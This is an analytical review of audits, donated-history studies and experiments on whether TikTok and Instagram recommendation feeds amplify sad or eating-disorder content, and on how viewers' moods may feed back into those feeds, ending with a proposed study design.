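| Any harmful content | 47% | 97% | 66% | 96% |

(The Foundation gives the first three TikTok percentages in the last column as shares of the harmful videos, which makes little difference when nearly all of them were harmful.)

On both platforms, the recommended feed was much darker than the popular posts under the same hashtags. This looks like amplification, but other differences between the two samples could also have contributed. Moderators probably check the most popular posts under well-known hashtags first, and Instagram's hashtag posts were ordinary feed posts rather than Reels. On TikTok, posts offering support or advice appeared regularly in the hashtag results, but only one appeared in the recommended feed. If the researchers engaged mainly with darker posts while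 browsing, the feed would have been following their behaviour by showing so few supportive ones.

The Foundation's accounts seem to have received hundreds of sad videos in succession. Rules against repetition did not keep these feeds well below 100% sad content, as had seemed likely they would in a real feed.

In a comparable test in 2023, the Foundation judged 99% of 100 Reels harmful. A fall from 99% to 97% is well within chance for samples of this size, and when nearly every Reel is harmful, there is little room to detect a change in either direction. Neither test followed a new Instagram account from its first Reel, so neither measured how quickly an Instagram feed drifts.

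Meta treats posts that break its rules differently from posts that are merely sad. When it launched Teen Accounts in September 2024, Instagram said it would stop recommending certain kinds of material to children, including suicide and self-harm content. In early 2025, after cutting back its proactive searches for some types of harmful content, Meta publicly promised to keep searching for suicide and self-harm posts that violate its rules. According to the Foundation, it declined to give a similar assurance about posts expressing intense depression, the kind that filled the Reels feed.

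The Foundation says it didn't try to imitate how teenagers use the apps, and that its results don't represent what a typical child with these interests would see. It claims that the recommendations are an accurate record of what the systems will serve to an account with this history, and that claim seems fair.

### A tester who reported feeling worse

TikTok has run tests of this kind itself. In October 2024, NPR and Kentucky Public Radio reviewed redacted passages of Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok (Michigan Public, 2024). A reporter could read all the blacked-out text after copying it into a new document (Louisville Public Media, 2024). Passionfruit, an online publication that drew on NPR's story, said that the documents discussed "filter bubbles" of negative content and that one TikTok employee had needed only twenty minutes to enter one. The employee reportedly added that the feed had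 lowered their mood.

Amnesty's testers in Kenya and France also needed about twenty minutes. The employee's remark about mood is more unusual, because the published tests recorded what the feeds contained but not how the testers felt. It supports the first half of the mood loop, in which the feed affects mood. But it comes from one person who was looking for a negative feed and may have expected to find it upsetting, and no second employee watched cheerful videos for comparison. Still, the remark comes from inside the company, and the employee had no obvious reason to invent it.

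A test like this is no evidence that mood affects what people watch. Someone testing how quickly a feed turns negative will watch the negative videos whatever their mood, because the test requires it. If the employee running the test felt sad by the twentieth minute, the sadness began at about the time the feed filled with negative videos, too late to have caused the change.

Real users have described how a low mood changed what they engaged with, and how their feeds followed. Hugo, a French interviewee whose friend had died by suicide, told Amnesty International that when he was unwell he found comfort in sad videos, liked them, and was then flooded with them. But his low mood probably began with his friend's death and not with TikTok, so his account can't show whether a feed could have started the process on its own.

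Amnesty's recordings might contain evidence of whether the testers' moods changed their viewing. Amnesty filmed the screen for all six accounts its testers ran, so the length of every pause before a skip should be measurable. If mood had an effect, the testers should have paused longer over sad-looking videos late in a session than early on, even though their instructions hadn't changed. Tiredness would also lengthen the pauses, but it should do so for videos about football and cooking too.

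## Whether scripted viewing resembles real viewing

TikTok usually responds to these tests, including the *Wall Street Journal*'s in 2021 and Amnesty's French study in 2025, by saying that real people don't use the app this way. The objection also applies to human testers, since someone told to rewatch every sad video isn't watching as she would at home.

A script can show that TikTok's system sends more sad videos to an account that lingers on them, provided the system treats the script as it would treat a person. The objection matters more for the much bigger claim that real users often end up with feeds like that of kentucky_96, the Journal account whose feed became 93% sad. That depends on how many people watch as that account did, which a script can't measure because its designers chose how it watches.

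If one user in a thousand watched that way, it would be wrong to say that users often get such feeds. But a million people could still have them, since TikTok already had a billion monthly active users in September 2021, according to *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*.

### Does TikTok treat a script like a person?

The objection would also defeat the smaller claim if TikTok's system treated bots differently from people. TikTok does try to detect bots. When Mosnar and colleagues ran scripted accounts on its website in January and February 2025, the company banned five during the audit and another 15 afterwards, mostly accounts that only watched videos and never liked or followed. The researchers suspect that the unreliable proxy servers they used to give the accounts a location exposed some of them. If TikTok suspects an account, it could presumably change the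 feed before banning the account.

Two of their checks suggest that the system still responded to the scripts as it would to viewers. They requested the accounts' data from TikTok under EU privacy law, and the viewing histories almost exactly matched what the software had watched. They also repeated some of the tests with new accounts and found no significant difference in the results. When the software watched videos with certain hashtags for longer, the share of those videos in the feed rose steadily.

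Accounts with identical behaviour can still receive very different feeds. In the summer of 2021, Boeker and Urman ran scripted accounts in pairs. One account performed an action, such as liking certain videos, while the other only scrolled. They completed 39 scenarios, most with about 20 runs, and collected 30,436 different posts. In the control scenarios, where neither account performed an action, about two-thirds of the videos differed. A single control account therefore gives a poor estimate of what a feed would have contained without the watching rule.

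The feeds diverged further when one twin followed creators, liked videos or watched some videos for longer. Choosing the videos by topic had a stronger effect than choosing them at random, so the system seems to respond more to a pattern in what an account watches than to how much it watches.

In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) measured how far consistent behavior can shift a feed. They ran 42 accounts between June and August 2024, most of which ran for about a week and were shown roughly 3,000 videos each. They used a language model to classify, from each video's description and hashtags, whether it matched the account's interest, which was gaming, food or both. The software replayed matching videos one to three times, liked them and followed their creators. It skipped all other videos after playing 5% to 10% of their length.

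Videos matching the account's interest made up 67.4% of what the gaming accounts saw and 52.3% of what the food accounts saw. Their share began to rise after an average of about 66 videos for gaming and 140 for food. Baumann and colleagues had no neutral baseline because TikTok removed the accounts that had no interests, but food made up only 2% to 4% of the feed in the first five gaming accounts they list. TikTok evidently shows accounts more of what they watch even when the subject is harmless, so the drift towards sad videos in other audits needs no special explanation.

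Martin Hilbert and colleagues studied the feeds of minors and stated a similar result in the title of a 2023 preprint, that algorithms "personalize minors' content after a single session, but not for their protection" (cited in *VLM as Policy*, 2025). In the title of the 2025 journal version, they attributed "actionable knowledge" about children and at-risk teenagers to the algorithms (cited in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, 2026). A single session is plausibly long enough, since Baumann and colleagues' accounts needed only 66 to 140 videos.

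### What real viewers add on YouTube

Researchers have compared scripts with people most directly on YouTube, although they studied political videos rather than sad ones. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, 2023) started with the desktop browsing records of 87,988 Americans and selected 125 viewing histories, deliberately including many from people who watched a lot of far-right videos.

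For each history, four accounts watched the same first 60 videos, which gave YouTube the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos in the real person's history. Of the other three, one always played the top suggestion beside the current video, one picked a random suggestion from that list, and one picked a random video from the homepage. With repeats, this produced 1,304 viewing sequences.

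On average, the accounts that followed YouTube's suggestions watched less partisan videos than the real people went on to watch. The gap was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's own preferences mostly determine what they watch, and that the recommender has, if anything, a moderating effect.

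This is good evidence that blindly following recommendations is a poor imitation of a committed viewer. It is much weaker evidence against the audits of sad content, because their scripts had a strong preference built in rather than watching whatever was recommended, and the audits measured how TikTok responded to that preference. YouTube viewers also choose from a list of suggestions, while TikTok plays the next video automatically. The YouTube results describe the system as it was in early 2023.

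This design also defines "preference" broadly, as any difference between what the real person watched and what the rule-following accounts watched. If YouTube's earlier suggestions had made someone angrier, and she then looked for angrier videos, those choices would count as preference. A similar experiment on sad videos would attribute the whole effect of a changed mood to the viewer, even if the feed had caused the change.

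Hosseinmardi and colleagues also looked at short bursts, when someone had watched several far-right videos among their last six. After a burst, real viewers watched more partisan videos than accounts that followed YouTube's suggestions. The researchers take this to mean that a burst reflects a change in the person, and that the recommender doesn't overreact to it. A run of sad videos on a bad evening might also reflect a change in the person, in which case the viewing record would show when the change happened but not why.

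Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used a simulation to explain why audits find amplification that doesn't appear in real users' records. They created 600 users and 600 videos on five political topics, from far left to far right. The recommender suggests videos that similar users have watched. In one simulation, new users pick at random from 20 suggestions, much as a script following recommendations would. For those who start with one far-right video, the far-right share of the suggestions rises from about 13% to 17% over 20 steps.

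In the other simulation, the recommender is the same, but users mostly pick what they like. On average, they watch fewer far-left and far-right videos than they would if they chose from the whole catalogue without a recommender. Extreme videos appeal to few people, so most users decline them when they appear, and the recommender learns from that. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that audits can reveal little about how common "rabbit holes" are unless they model what users want. They present the simulation as a possible explanation, not a realistic model of YouTube.

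The argument may not apply well to sad videos. It relies on extreme content being niche, and mental-health content is not. TikTok has about as many posts with the general mental-health hashtag as with the one for sports, according to the analytics firm Sprout Social. Videos about self-harm are probably much rarer, so the argument may fit them better. The simulated users also have fixed tastes, so the simulation leaves out the mood loop.

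### What real TikTok histories contain

Two groups have collected viewing histories from TikTok users. Vombatkere, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, used records that 347 people had requested from the company and donated. They analysed the first 1,000 videos in the histories of the 220 users who had at least that many. They counted a video as personalised if it met any of seven conditions, such as sharing a hashtag with a recent video that the user had liked or watched to the end.

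For real users, at least half of the videos met a condition at most points in the feed. The share was 31% for five scripted accounts, most of which chose at random whether to watch, skip, like or follow, and 20% when the researchers shuffled the videos among users. Since about 20% of videos seem to meet a condition by coincidence, Vombatkere and colleagues estimate that TikTok chose 30% to 50% of the videos based on users' interests.

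Real viewing is therefore consistent enough for TikTok to personalise more than for a script that behaves randomly. But the 30% to 50% covers all of a person's interests, while Baumann and colleagues' gaming accounts received 67% on a single subject. The comparison is rough because the two studies measured different things in different years, but it suggests that a script with one interest gets a much narrower feed than a typical person. The donor study's conditions don't distinguish sad videos from any others, so it can't show how many donors had sad feeds.

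The second collection is larger and does sort videos by subject. The Washington Post's *Spending hours on TikTok?* (2025) drew on the histories of 1,100 users, which contained roughly 15 million videos from six months of 2024. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'?* (2025) reprinted the Post's analysis of how "sticky" mental-health videos are, which covers 14.8 million videos from nearly 900 US users. The reporters sorted the videos using keywords in their transcripts and on-screen text. For each mental-health video, they counted how many of the previous 50 videos and how many of the next 50 were also about mental health. They then averaged the difference separately for videos that users had watched at least 90% of and videos they had skipped.

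It took 2.2 skips, on average, to undo the effect of watching one mental-health video in full. For videos about cats or politics, it took 1.3. These figures make it possible to estimate how often a user would have to finish such videos for their number to grow. Suppose she finishes a fraction *p* of them and skips the rest. If each full viewing adds one unit and each skip removes 1/2.2 of a unit, the two balance when

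*p = (1 − p)/2.2*

which gives *p* = 1/3.2, or about 31%. For cat videos, the same calculation gives 1/2.3, or about 43%. A user who finished a third of each kind and skipped the rest would see the mental-health videos multiply slightly and the cat videos dwindle. The calculation assumes that the effects simply add up, and it ignores videos that she half-watches. It does suggest that a feed can drift for someone whose habits are far milder than a script's.

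A TikTok spokesperson called the method incomplete and said it doesn't "reflect the reality of how our recommendation system works", although the accounts were not bots.

A weakness of the method is that it compares the feed before and after a viewing that the user chose. Someone who finishes one sad video on a bad evening will probably finish several, so the rise that follows the first includes the effect of the others. Mental-health videos could seem stickier than cat videos partly because people watch them in runs. Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who worked with the Post on related research, suggested that the topic may be sticky because it is one "that a user only wants to engage with sometimes". Her explanation concerns the viewer's changing interest, although the headline result seems to describe the algorithm.

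A script could help separate the effect of a viewer's mood from that of the recommendation system. It would flip a coin to decide whether to finish or skip each mental-health video, and researchers would then make the Post's before-and-after comparison. Since mood would not affect which videos the script finished, any difference between finished and skipped videos would be due to the system.

In the Post's data, users who watched videos about romantic relationships were more likely to encounter mental-health videos later. This closely matches the Journal's 2021 audit, in which the kentucky_96 account received a run of relationship videos before its feed filled with videos about depression. Real viewers' feeds seem to drift in the same direction, though the Post's result doesn't show how far they usually drift.

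Individual cases suggest that real users' feeds often don't drift as far. Amy Russell told the Post that she couldn't get ADHD videos off her feed, but only about 9% of the videos she received were about mental health. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm*, the January 2026 audit, the figure was about 45% for accounts that lingered on mental-health videos. Russell's 9% is an average over the whole period that the Post examined, however, and her feed may have been much more concentrated on some days. "Sad" would also be the wrong word for many of these videos, which she said had led to a diagnosis that changed her life for the better.

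Surveys of patients give higher figures but cover a narrower group. Le and colleagues cite a survey of 78 TikTok users at an Italian centre for young people with eating disorders, in which 43% said that TikTok had shown them unsolicited content promoting eating disorders as a lifestyle. These patients were already ill and were relying on memory, so the survey is weak evidence of how many other users see such content.

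A better estimate would come from counting how many people in a large set of donated histories had, say, a week in which sad videos filled a fifth of the feed. The Post's averages don't give that number. People who donated their histories to the Post may also differ from TikTok users in general, since people who already worry about their feeds have more reason to take part.

The audits are mainly concerned with teenagers, but the Post interviewed adults. Adults' histories can't show how teenagers watch, though they may be a reasonable guide to how the system treats teenagers. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* cites a 2025 audit in which accounts registered to under-18s encountered harmful content at nearly the same rate as adult accounts, and another in which minors sometimes encountered more.

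### Where scripts exaggerate drift

A typical audit script skips almost everything except sad videos, and this probably exaggerates drift more than the replaying does. Vombatkere and colleagues analysed people's viewing histories, comparing the 40 users with the most personalised feeds with the 40 whose feeds were least personalised. Users in both groups skipped only about one video in ten within the first second. On average, the first group watched 93% of each video's length and the second group 84%.

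In the invented model, the strong script played every sad video twice and left other videos a fifth of the way through, and its feed was 43.6% sad after three updates. A person who played every sad video twice but watched other videos 84% of the way through would have a feed that was 12% sad after three updates and about half sad after ten.

The 84% may be too high for a typical video. Mosnar and colleagues cite earlier research on donated histories which found that people don't finish most videos, so replays and videos left running have probably raised the average. The drift for a real viewer with this habit should therefore fall somewhere between the two results, depending on how quickly she swipes past videos that don't interest her.

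Perfect consistency matters less in the model. Suppose the viewer swipes past everything else as the script does, but replays only half of the sad videos and swipes past the rest. She plays each sad video 1.1 times on average, and her feed is 30% sad after three updates. Her feed drifts less than the script's, but much more than the feed of the person who watches other videos normally.

Having no other interests also has a large effect. Amnesty's mixed-interest accounts hardly drifted, and Baumann and colleagues' results suggest why the size of the effect varies. Once the feeds had settled, food took up about 53% of the feed for accounts interested only in food, and gaming about 68% for accounts interested only in gaming. Accounts interested in both received 49% gaming and 18% food, and a third of their feed matched neither interest. Adding a second interest therefore cut food by two-thirds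 but gaming by just over a quarter.

For a real teenager, sad videos could end up like either food or gaming. They might shrink to a small part of her feed, as they did for Amnesty's accounts, or crowd out other interests that are harder for TikTok to match.

Scripted accounts also keep watching when a person might stop. Kailey Stephen-Lane, a 30-year-old with obsessive compulsive disorder, told the Post she had temporarily stopped using TikTok because the videos were making her symptoms worse. Leaving the app stops both loops while she is away. An audit that always runs its full ten hours includes later hours that a person in her position would have skipped.

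### Where scripts understate drift

Most audits of sad content have used scripts that only watch videos. In Vombatkere and colleagues' study, users with the most personalised feeds liked 14% of their videos, compared with 3% for those with the least personalised feeds. They also followed the creators of 30% of their videos, compared with 2%. Likes and follows may have made their feeds more personalised, but people also like more videos when a feed suits them. The comparison is also partly circular, because several of the study's criteria for a personalised video involve likes or follows.

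Likes may take time to affect a feed, if they affect it at all. In Mosnar and colleagues' audit, accounts that liked videos on chosen subjects saw a falling share of videos on those subjects for about the first 1,000 videos. The share then rose sharply and overtook the share for accounts that only watched. TikTok's records lacked most of the likes, so it is unclear what caused the later rise. A researcher who stopped the audit after a few hundred videos would have concluded that liking reduced drift.

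Real users also search. The accounts in *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* searched on the first day, half with phrases expressing distress and half with requests for help. All started with a similar share of mental-health videos. The share dropped sharply on the second day for accounts that didn't linger on those videos, then held steady for the rest of the week.

The researchers interpret this as a lasting effect of one day's searches, but it could equally be the level that any new account receives, because every account in the study searched. The searches did affect what the feeds contained, though. Among accounts that lingered on the subject, those that had searched for help received more supportive videos than harmful ones on average, while those whose searches had expressed distress received more harmful videos than supportive ones. Amnesty's scripts never searched, so its audit couldn't have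 detected this effect.

Newer scripts recognise relevant videos better than keyword lists do, but they still make mistakes. The accounts in this audit used a language model that examined captions, hashtags, on-screen text and images. The researchers checked it against one person's labels for 100 videos. Its F1 score, which falls below 100% when the model misses videos or raises false alarms, was 77% for mental-health videos and 65% for potentially harmful ones. These mistakes would have made the accounts' signals to TikTok less clear.

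The software also needed about seven seconds to capture and classify each video, so it played every unwanted video for at least that long. It played relevant videos for about 32 seconds, roughly 4.6 times as long. A teenager who swipes away a dull clip after one second could send a much clearer signal, even if she watched fewer sad videos.

Account age is probably the least studied difference. Most scripted accounts are hours or days old, while a teenager may have used hers for years. Hosseinmardi and colleagues tested whether the length of a viewing history matters on YouTube, again with far-right videos. They ran accounts based on 44 histories. Some accounts watched 30 far-right videos and others watched 120 before switching to the history of someone who watched moderate news.

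Far-right videos almost disappeared from the suggestions beside the current video after accounts watched 30 to 40 moderate ones, however long their earlier history. The homepage changed more slowly, especially for accounts with the longer history. It still showed a small share of far-right videos after 90 moderate ones.

If TikTok's For You feed behaves more like YouTube's homepage, sad videos would be harder to remove from an old account than from Amnesty's accounts, whose feeds lost much of their sad content within days after the software changed what it watched. Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (July 2026) describes similar persistence, with real users complaining that unwanted videos keep coming even after they skip them or press "Not Interested". Researchers could test the idea by replaying donated viewing histories of different lengths on new accounts,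 making all the accounts then skip sad videos, and counting how many videos each feed takes to recover.

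## Evidence on how mood changes what people watch

For the mood loop to occur, sad content has to lower a viewer's mood, and the lower mood has to make her watch more sad content. Only studies of people can test these two effects. If either is missing, there is no loop, however quickly the feed responds to her.

### An experiment on both links

The best test of both links, *Web-browsing patterns reflect and shape mood and mental health* (Kelly and Sharot, 2024), used webpages instead of videos. It included four studies with 1,145 adults. In the first two, people browsed freely, rated their mood before and after, and submitted their browsing histories. The researchers scored each page by the percentage of its words that were strongly negative, such as "danger".

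People who started in a worse mood browsed slightly more negative pages, and people who browsed more negative pages felt slightly worse afterwards, even after the researchers allowed for their starting mood. Among the 400 people whose moods the second study analysed, the correlation between starting mood and negative browsing was about −0.10, so starting mood accounted for about 1% of the variation in negative browsing. Something else, such as a bad day at work, could have both lowered someone's mood and sent them looking for gloomy news.

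The third study was an experiment with 102 people. Each person read two pages, either from a set of six very negative pages or from a set of six neutral ones, then rated their mood again and browsed freely for ten minutes. Those who had read the negative pages felt worse by about half a standard deviation, a moderate effect. (The group averages printed in the paper show the opposite, apparently because of a labelling mistake.) On the pages they then chose, an average of 3.4% of the words were negative, compared with 2.6% for the other group. That is about 30% more, or 0.44 standard deviations.

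The result for mood is convincing, but the result for browsing is less secure. If the true effect were 0.44, an experiment of this size would detect it only about 60% of the time. Kelly and Sharot didn't randomly assign people to the two groups, although they ran the groups within 35 minutes of each other using identical advertisements, which probably made them similar. They also excluded 37 of the 139 participants because their histories contained too little text. If people in a low mood were more likely to watch videos or give up, these exclusions could have changed the comparison.

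It is also unclear whether mood caused the change in browsing. Kelly and Sharot changed people's mood by changing what they read, which could have had other effects too. Someone who has just read about a crime may look up the trial out of curiosity, without feeling any worse. The researchers conclude that the relationship is causal in both directions. To be sure that mood affects browsing, they would need to lower people's mood without showing them anything they might want to follow up.

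The invented model gives a rough idea of how much drift an effect of this size could cause. Suppose a viewer starts with no preference, but the feed lowers her mood and she plays sad videos 30% longer than others from the first round on. After ten updates, 11% of her feed is sad, compared with 5% if her mood had no effect and 34% under the much stronger mood effect assumed earlier. The 11% is only an illustration, because choosing pages with more negative words isn't the same as watching sad videos for longer. But a mood effect that shows up in an experiment could be hard to spot in a real feed, because two of Amnesty's scripts with the same watching rule could differ by more than 15 percentage points.

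Web browsing also differs from TikTok in that a person has to choose to open a negative page, while a TikTok viewer decides only when to leave a video. Kelly and Sharot scored only text and had no record of how long people spent on each page. They suggest that future studies add video and timing.

### Do short videos lower mood?

Experiments with short videos have mostly been about appearance. *A Double‐Edged Sword Perspective on Young Australians' Use of Social Media*, a research review, describes an experiment in which 120 women aged 17 to 25 watched TikTok videos about either fitness or art. The women who watched fitness videos ended up in a worse mood and more inclined to compare their looks with other people's, but they were no less satisfied with their bodies.

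Short videos can therefore lower mood within a session. But the fitness videos seem to have done so by making viewers compare themselves unfavourably with the people in them, and a viewer has less reason to do that when she sees a stranger crying. She might feel sad for the stranger or less alone, as Hugo did when sad videos comforted him after his friend's death.

The kind of video people watch probably matters more than how long they watch. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come*, a review of research on TikTok and eating disorders, cites two meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others). One found that videos of idealised bodies on TikTok harmed viewers' body image more than photos on Instagram did. The other found no significant link between body image and how much short video people watched. An hour on TikTok could therefore affect two people very differently, which is a reason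 to measure what each person saw.

Fast scrolling may weaken the effect of sad videos on a viewer's mood. "Nikki", a 24-year-old in Manila, told Amnesty International that people who are "just scrolling" don't feel anything about a post because they have no time to process it. If she is right, sad videos may affect the mood only of viewers who already linger on them.

### Does low mood make people linger?

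*Research Insights on 'Problematic Use of Short Video'* reviews evidence that heavy users turn to short videos to change how they feel. Someone who opens TikTok to cheer herself up should swipe past a sad clip faster than usual, which would slow the feed's drift toward sad content.

The studies closest to this question mostly compare people with more and fewer symptoms of depression. In *One-shot intervention reduces online engagement with distorted content*, 418 people used a simulated Twitter feed, and those with more symptoms over the previous two weeks liked and retweeted at higher rates (correlations of 0.23 and 0.22). This suggests that depressed people could send a feed stronger explicit signals. But each correlation accounts for only about 5% of the variation, and a two-week average of symptoms can't show what happens when a person's mood falls during an evening.

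Studies of where people look come closer to measuring lingering, and they give the mood loop less support. *Attention Allocation for Dysphoric Information in Adults with Depression Symptoms* reports experiments that tracked how long people looked at sad and neutral faces. In the third, people with more severe symptoms did not favor the sad faces any more than other participants did. Participants overall looked at the neutral faces about a quarter of a second longer than the sad ones, in viewing times of around seven seconds.

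*Adaptive Attentional Regulation to Emotional Faces in Subclinical Depression* compared 77 people with high or low levels of depressive symptoms. When the screen showed eight faces, the high-symptom group spent less time than the low-symptom group looking at happy faces and about the same time looking at sad ones. This difference did not appear with four or twelve faces, so the result may not be reliable.

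If low mood makes people leave other videos sooner, the mood loop could run even if low mood doesn't make sad videos more appealing. In the invented model, a viewer who leaves other videos a quarter sooner (*b* falls from 0.2 to 0.15) shifts the feed exactly as much as one who stays a third longer on sad ones (*a* rises from 0.2 to 0.27). A study that recorded only how long people watched sad videos would miss the first effect.

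The evidence that mood changes what people watch consists of one modest result about webpages, a weak correlation with liking and retweeting, and studies of faces in which people mostly spent no extra time on sad ones. Photographs of faces are very different from videos, which have music, a story and a stranger's voice, and looking longer at a photograph doesn't bring up more like it.

People can also linger on upsetting videos for reasons unrelated to mood. *'Falling down the rabbit hole'*, an interview study of young people with eating disorders, includes the theme "Morbid Curiosity". In another theme, "View One, See More", participants described watching a single video and then being unable to escape similar ones.

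### Feeds that match a user's condition

Other studies have compared the feeds of unwell and well people. These feeds belong to real users with their own searches, likes and years of habits, so the usual objection to scripted accounts doesn't apply.

Griffiths, Harris and colleagues (2024), in *Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?*, analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 without, or nearly 380 videos per person per day. *How Social Media Targets Women With Eating Disorders*, an article about the study, reports that people with eating disorders received 335% more dieting videos, 146% more appearance videos and 142% more exercise videos than those without. Michigan State University's *Ask the expert* (2026) adds that the videos were more problematic for people with more severe disorders.

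Meta found a similar pattern among teenagers on Instagram, according to an internal document described in Reuters' *Exclusive-Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025). During the 2023–24 school year, the company asked 1,149 teenagers how often they felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, then sampled what they had seen over three months. The 223 who often felt bad saw more "eating disorder adjacent" content than the rest. Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens* carries the full Reuters story, including the figures for both groups.

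| Study | Content | Unwell or dissatisfied users | Other users | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Griffiths and colleagues, TikTok | Dieting | 335% more | – | 4.4 |
| Griffiths and colleagues, TikTok | Appearance | 146% more | – | 2.5 |
| Griffiths and colleagues, TikTok | Exercise | 142% more | – | 2.4 |
| Meta, Instagram | Body-focused or close to eating-disorder content | 10.5% of posts | 3.3% of posts | 3.2 |
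| Meta, Instagram | Mature themes, risky behaviour, cruelty and suffering | 27% of posts | 13.6% of posts | 2.0 |

The "suffering" category is probably the closest to the sad videos in the audits, but Reuters didn't report it separately. Neither study measured sad content specifically, so they support the audits only by analogy.

The feeds clearly differ, but both loops predict that they would. To see why, suppose that an ordinary feed is 5% sad and three girls each have a feed that is about 16% sad, roughly the gap that Meta found for body-focused content. In the invented model, all three could have got there in under ten updates or so:

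- Dana is mildly curious about sad videos, and her mood never changes. Her feed, as before, is 17% sad after ten updates.
- Priya had no preference when she joined. The few sad videos in her feed lowered her mood, she lingered on the next ones, and her feed passed 16% between the seventh and eighth updates.
- Ellie was depressed before she opened the app. She watches exactly as Dana does, but because of her illness. Her feed is also 17% sad after ten updates, and the videos may not have made her any worse.

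A comparison at a single moment would show that Priya and Ellie both feel low and have sad feeds, but not that the feed contributed to Priya's low mood and only followed Ellie's. Even if most unwell users were like Ellie, the comparison would still show a large gap between the feeds of unwell and well users.

Meta asked teenagers how they felt after using Instagram, so a girl whose feed happened to contain many posts about bodies had more chances to feel bad and be placed in the high group. The feed could have caused the feelings used to form the groups, instead of responding to them. Meta's researchers wrote that "it is not possible to establish the causal direction", and noted that teenagers who felt bad might be looking for such posts.

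Jenny Radesky, a pediatrics professor at the University of Michigan who reviewed the document for Reuters, thought the results supported the idea that Instagram profiles vulnerable teenagers and shows them more harmful content. She noted that much of what people see comes from the feed, not from searches. This makes deliberate searching a less likely explanation, but it doesn't distinguish Priya from Ellie, since neither had to search for anything.

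Michigan State University says that people with eating disorders received more of these videos whether or not they engaged with them. If so, deliberate signals such as likes can't explain the difference. But Griffiths and colleagues say they modelled liking, and TikTok also learns from watch time. The study therefore doesn't show that TikTok could identify an eating disorder without data on the viewer's behaviour.

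Following people over time would help more than collecting larger samples. A researcher would enrol new users before their feeds had adapted to them, then check whether the feed or the mood changed first. Most work on TikTok and eating disorders isn't designed to do this. According to the review *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, the most common method is to code samples of videos for recurring themes, which doesn't measure viewers. The University of Melbourne's *TikTok use among people with and without eating disorders* describes a project by Griffiths and others that will examine how viewing changes over time. It could show whether people with eating disorders watch differently late at night or after a run of similar videos. A single month of data from people who were already ill couldn't show how the illness and the feed developed together.

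A feed that matches someone's condition isn't necessarily bad for them. Researchers at Loughborough, Bristol and Melbourne interviewed 31 British adults with current or past eating disorders. According to Loughborough University's *New research shows social media algorithms can both harm and help people*, these adults said that platforms repeatedly steered them to harmful posts about diet and appearance, but that they also found support and recovery content there.

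### A feed that outlasted a mood

According to Amnesty, Luis, the student with bipolar disorder, deliberately engaged with videos that reflected his own depressive or anxious thoughts when he felt that way. His account, which relies on memory, bears on both loops and describes the second link of the mood loop, in which a low mood changes what a person watches.

Luis's TikTok feed didn't change when his mood lifted. He told Amnesty that his "preferred content changes very much" from one day to the next, but TikTok estimates his preferences from his earlier viewing, and that estimate can outlast the mood that shaped it.

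His feed could stay sad after his mood improved, even if he stopped favouring sad videos overnight. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80% of his feed is sad when his mood starts to lift, and that each later session moves this share 30% of the way back to an ordinary 5%. The feed would be 58% sad after one session, 42% after two and 31% after three. If his low mood halved in strength between sessions, only an eighth of it would remain after the third.

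The delay could restart the mood loop. Luis said that seeing sad videos on a happy day "messes me up". If they lowered his mood, he might start lingering on them again before the estimate had faded. A person can therefore get a sad feed for days without feeling low, and then feel low partly because of it. "Francis", a student in the Philippines, told Amnesty that liking one relatable sad video turned his whole feed sad, and that this then affected how he felt.

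Luis's case suggests a way to study how mood changes what people watch. In bipolar disorder, mood can change for reasons that have nothing to do with an app. If his viewing changed after each such mood change, that would be better evidence than comparing him with a healthy person, because his age, phone and tastes would be the same before and after. Amnesty had only his recollections. If he had donated his viewing history, it would have shown whether he watched differently when he was low.

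### A test that would isolate the mood loop

A study can't use a live account to test whether mood changes what people watch, because the feed would adapt. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026), a small, temporary change to part of a platform's feed raised total use by about 2% and night-time use by nearly 15% in the week it ran, and engagement stayed higher for several weeks. The researchers argue that the recommender had adapted. If a study added sad videos to people's TikTok feeds, later lingering could likewise reflect what the recommender had learned rather than a change in mood.

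The test would therefore run in the researchers' own app, on a fixed, unpersonalised feed, which is the bottom right cell of the four-way comparison described earlier. It could build on *Combating weight-stigmatization in online spaces*, which randomly assigned people to one of four sets of TikTok videos, measured their mood before and after, and asked how likely they were to continue watching. The new test would record how many seconds people watched instead of asking how likely they were to continue.

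The study would have three stages. First, participants would rate their mood and swipe freely through the same 40 videos, ten of them sad, while the app timed each one. The times would give each person's starting habits, the *a* and *b* of the invented model. In the second stage, participants would watch a 20-minute set of videos without skipping, so that everyone in a group saw the same amount of sad content, and then spend five minutes on a task. In the third, they would rate their mood again and swipe freely through 40 new videos, ten of them sad, in the same order for everyone.

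For the second stage, we would randomly assign each person to one of four groups. The table shows what each group would do and how the time it spends on sad videos, relative to other videos, should then change under each of two explanations.

| Videos in the second stage | Task afterwards | If low mood causes lingering | If interest in the subject causes lingering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 sad | Neutral puzzle | No change | No change |
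| Half sad | Neutral puzzle | Rises | Rises |
| 1 in 20 sad | Write about a sad memory | Rises | No change |
| Half sad | Listen to comedy | Little change | Rises |

Sad videos could change both mood and interest, so the second group alone would leave the same ambiguity as Kelly and Sharot's experiment. The last two groups separate these two effects. Writing about a sad memory should lower mood without adding sad videos, and comedy should lift mood after the sad videos have already played. The mood ratings would show whether the tasks changed mood as intended. A third possibility is that people in a low mood look for something funnier, in which case the third group would watch less of the sad videos than it did at the start.

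The researchers would need about 80 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.44 standard deviations between two groups. Small studies that report a significant effect tend to overestimate it, so it would be safer to plan for an effect half as large, which would take about 320 people per group, or nearly 1,300 across four groups. The TikTok employee who felt lower after a test knew its purpose, so the researchers should describe this study to participants in general terms and explain it fully afterwards.

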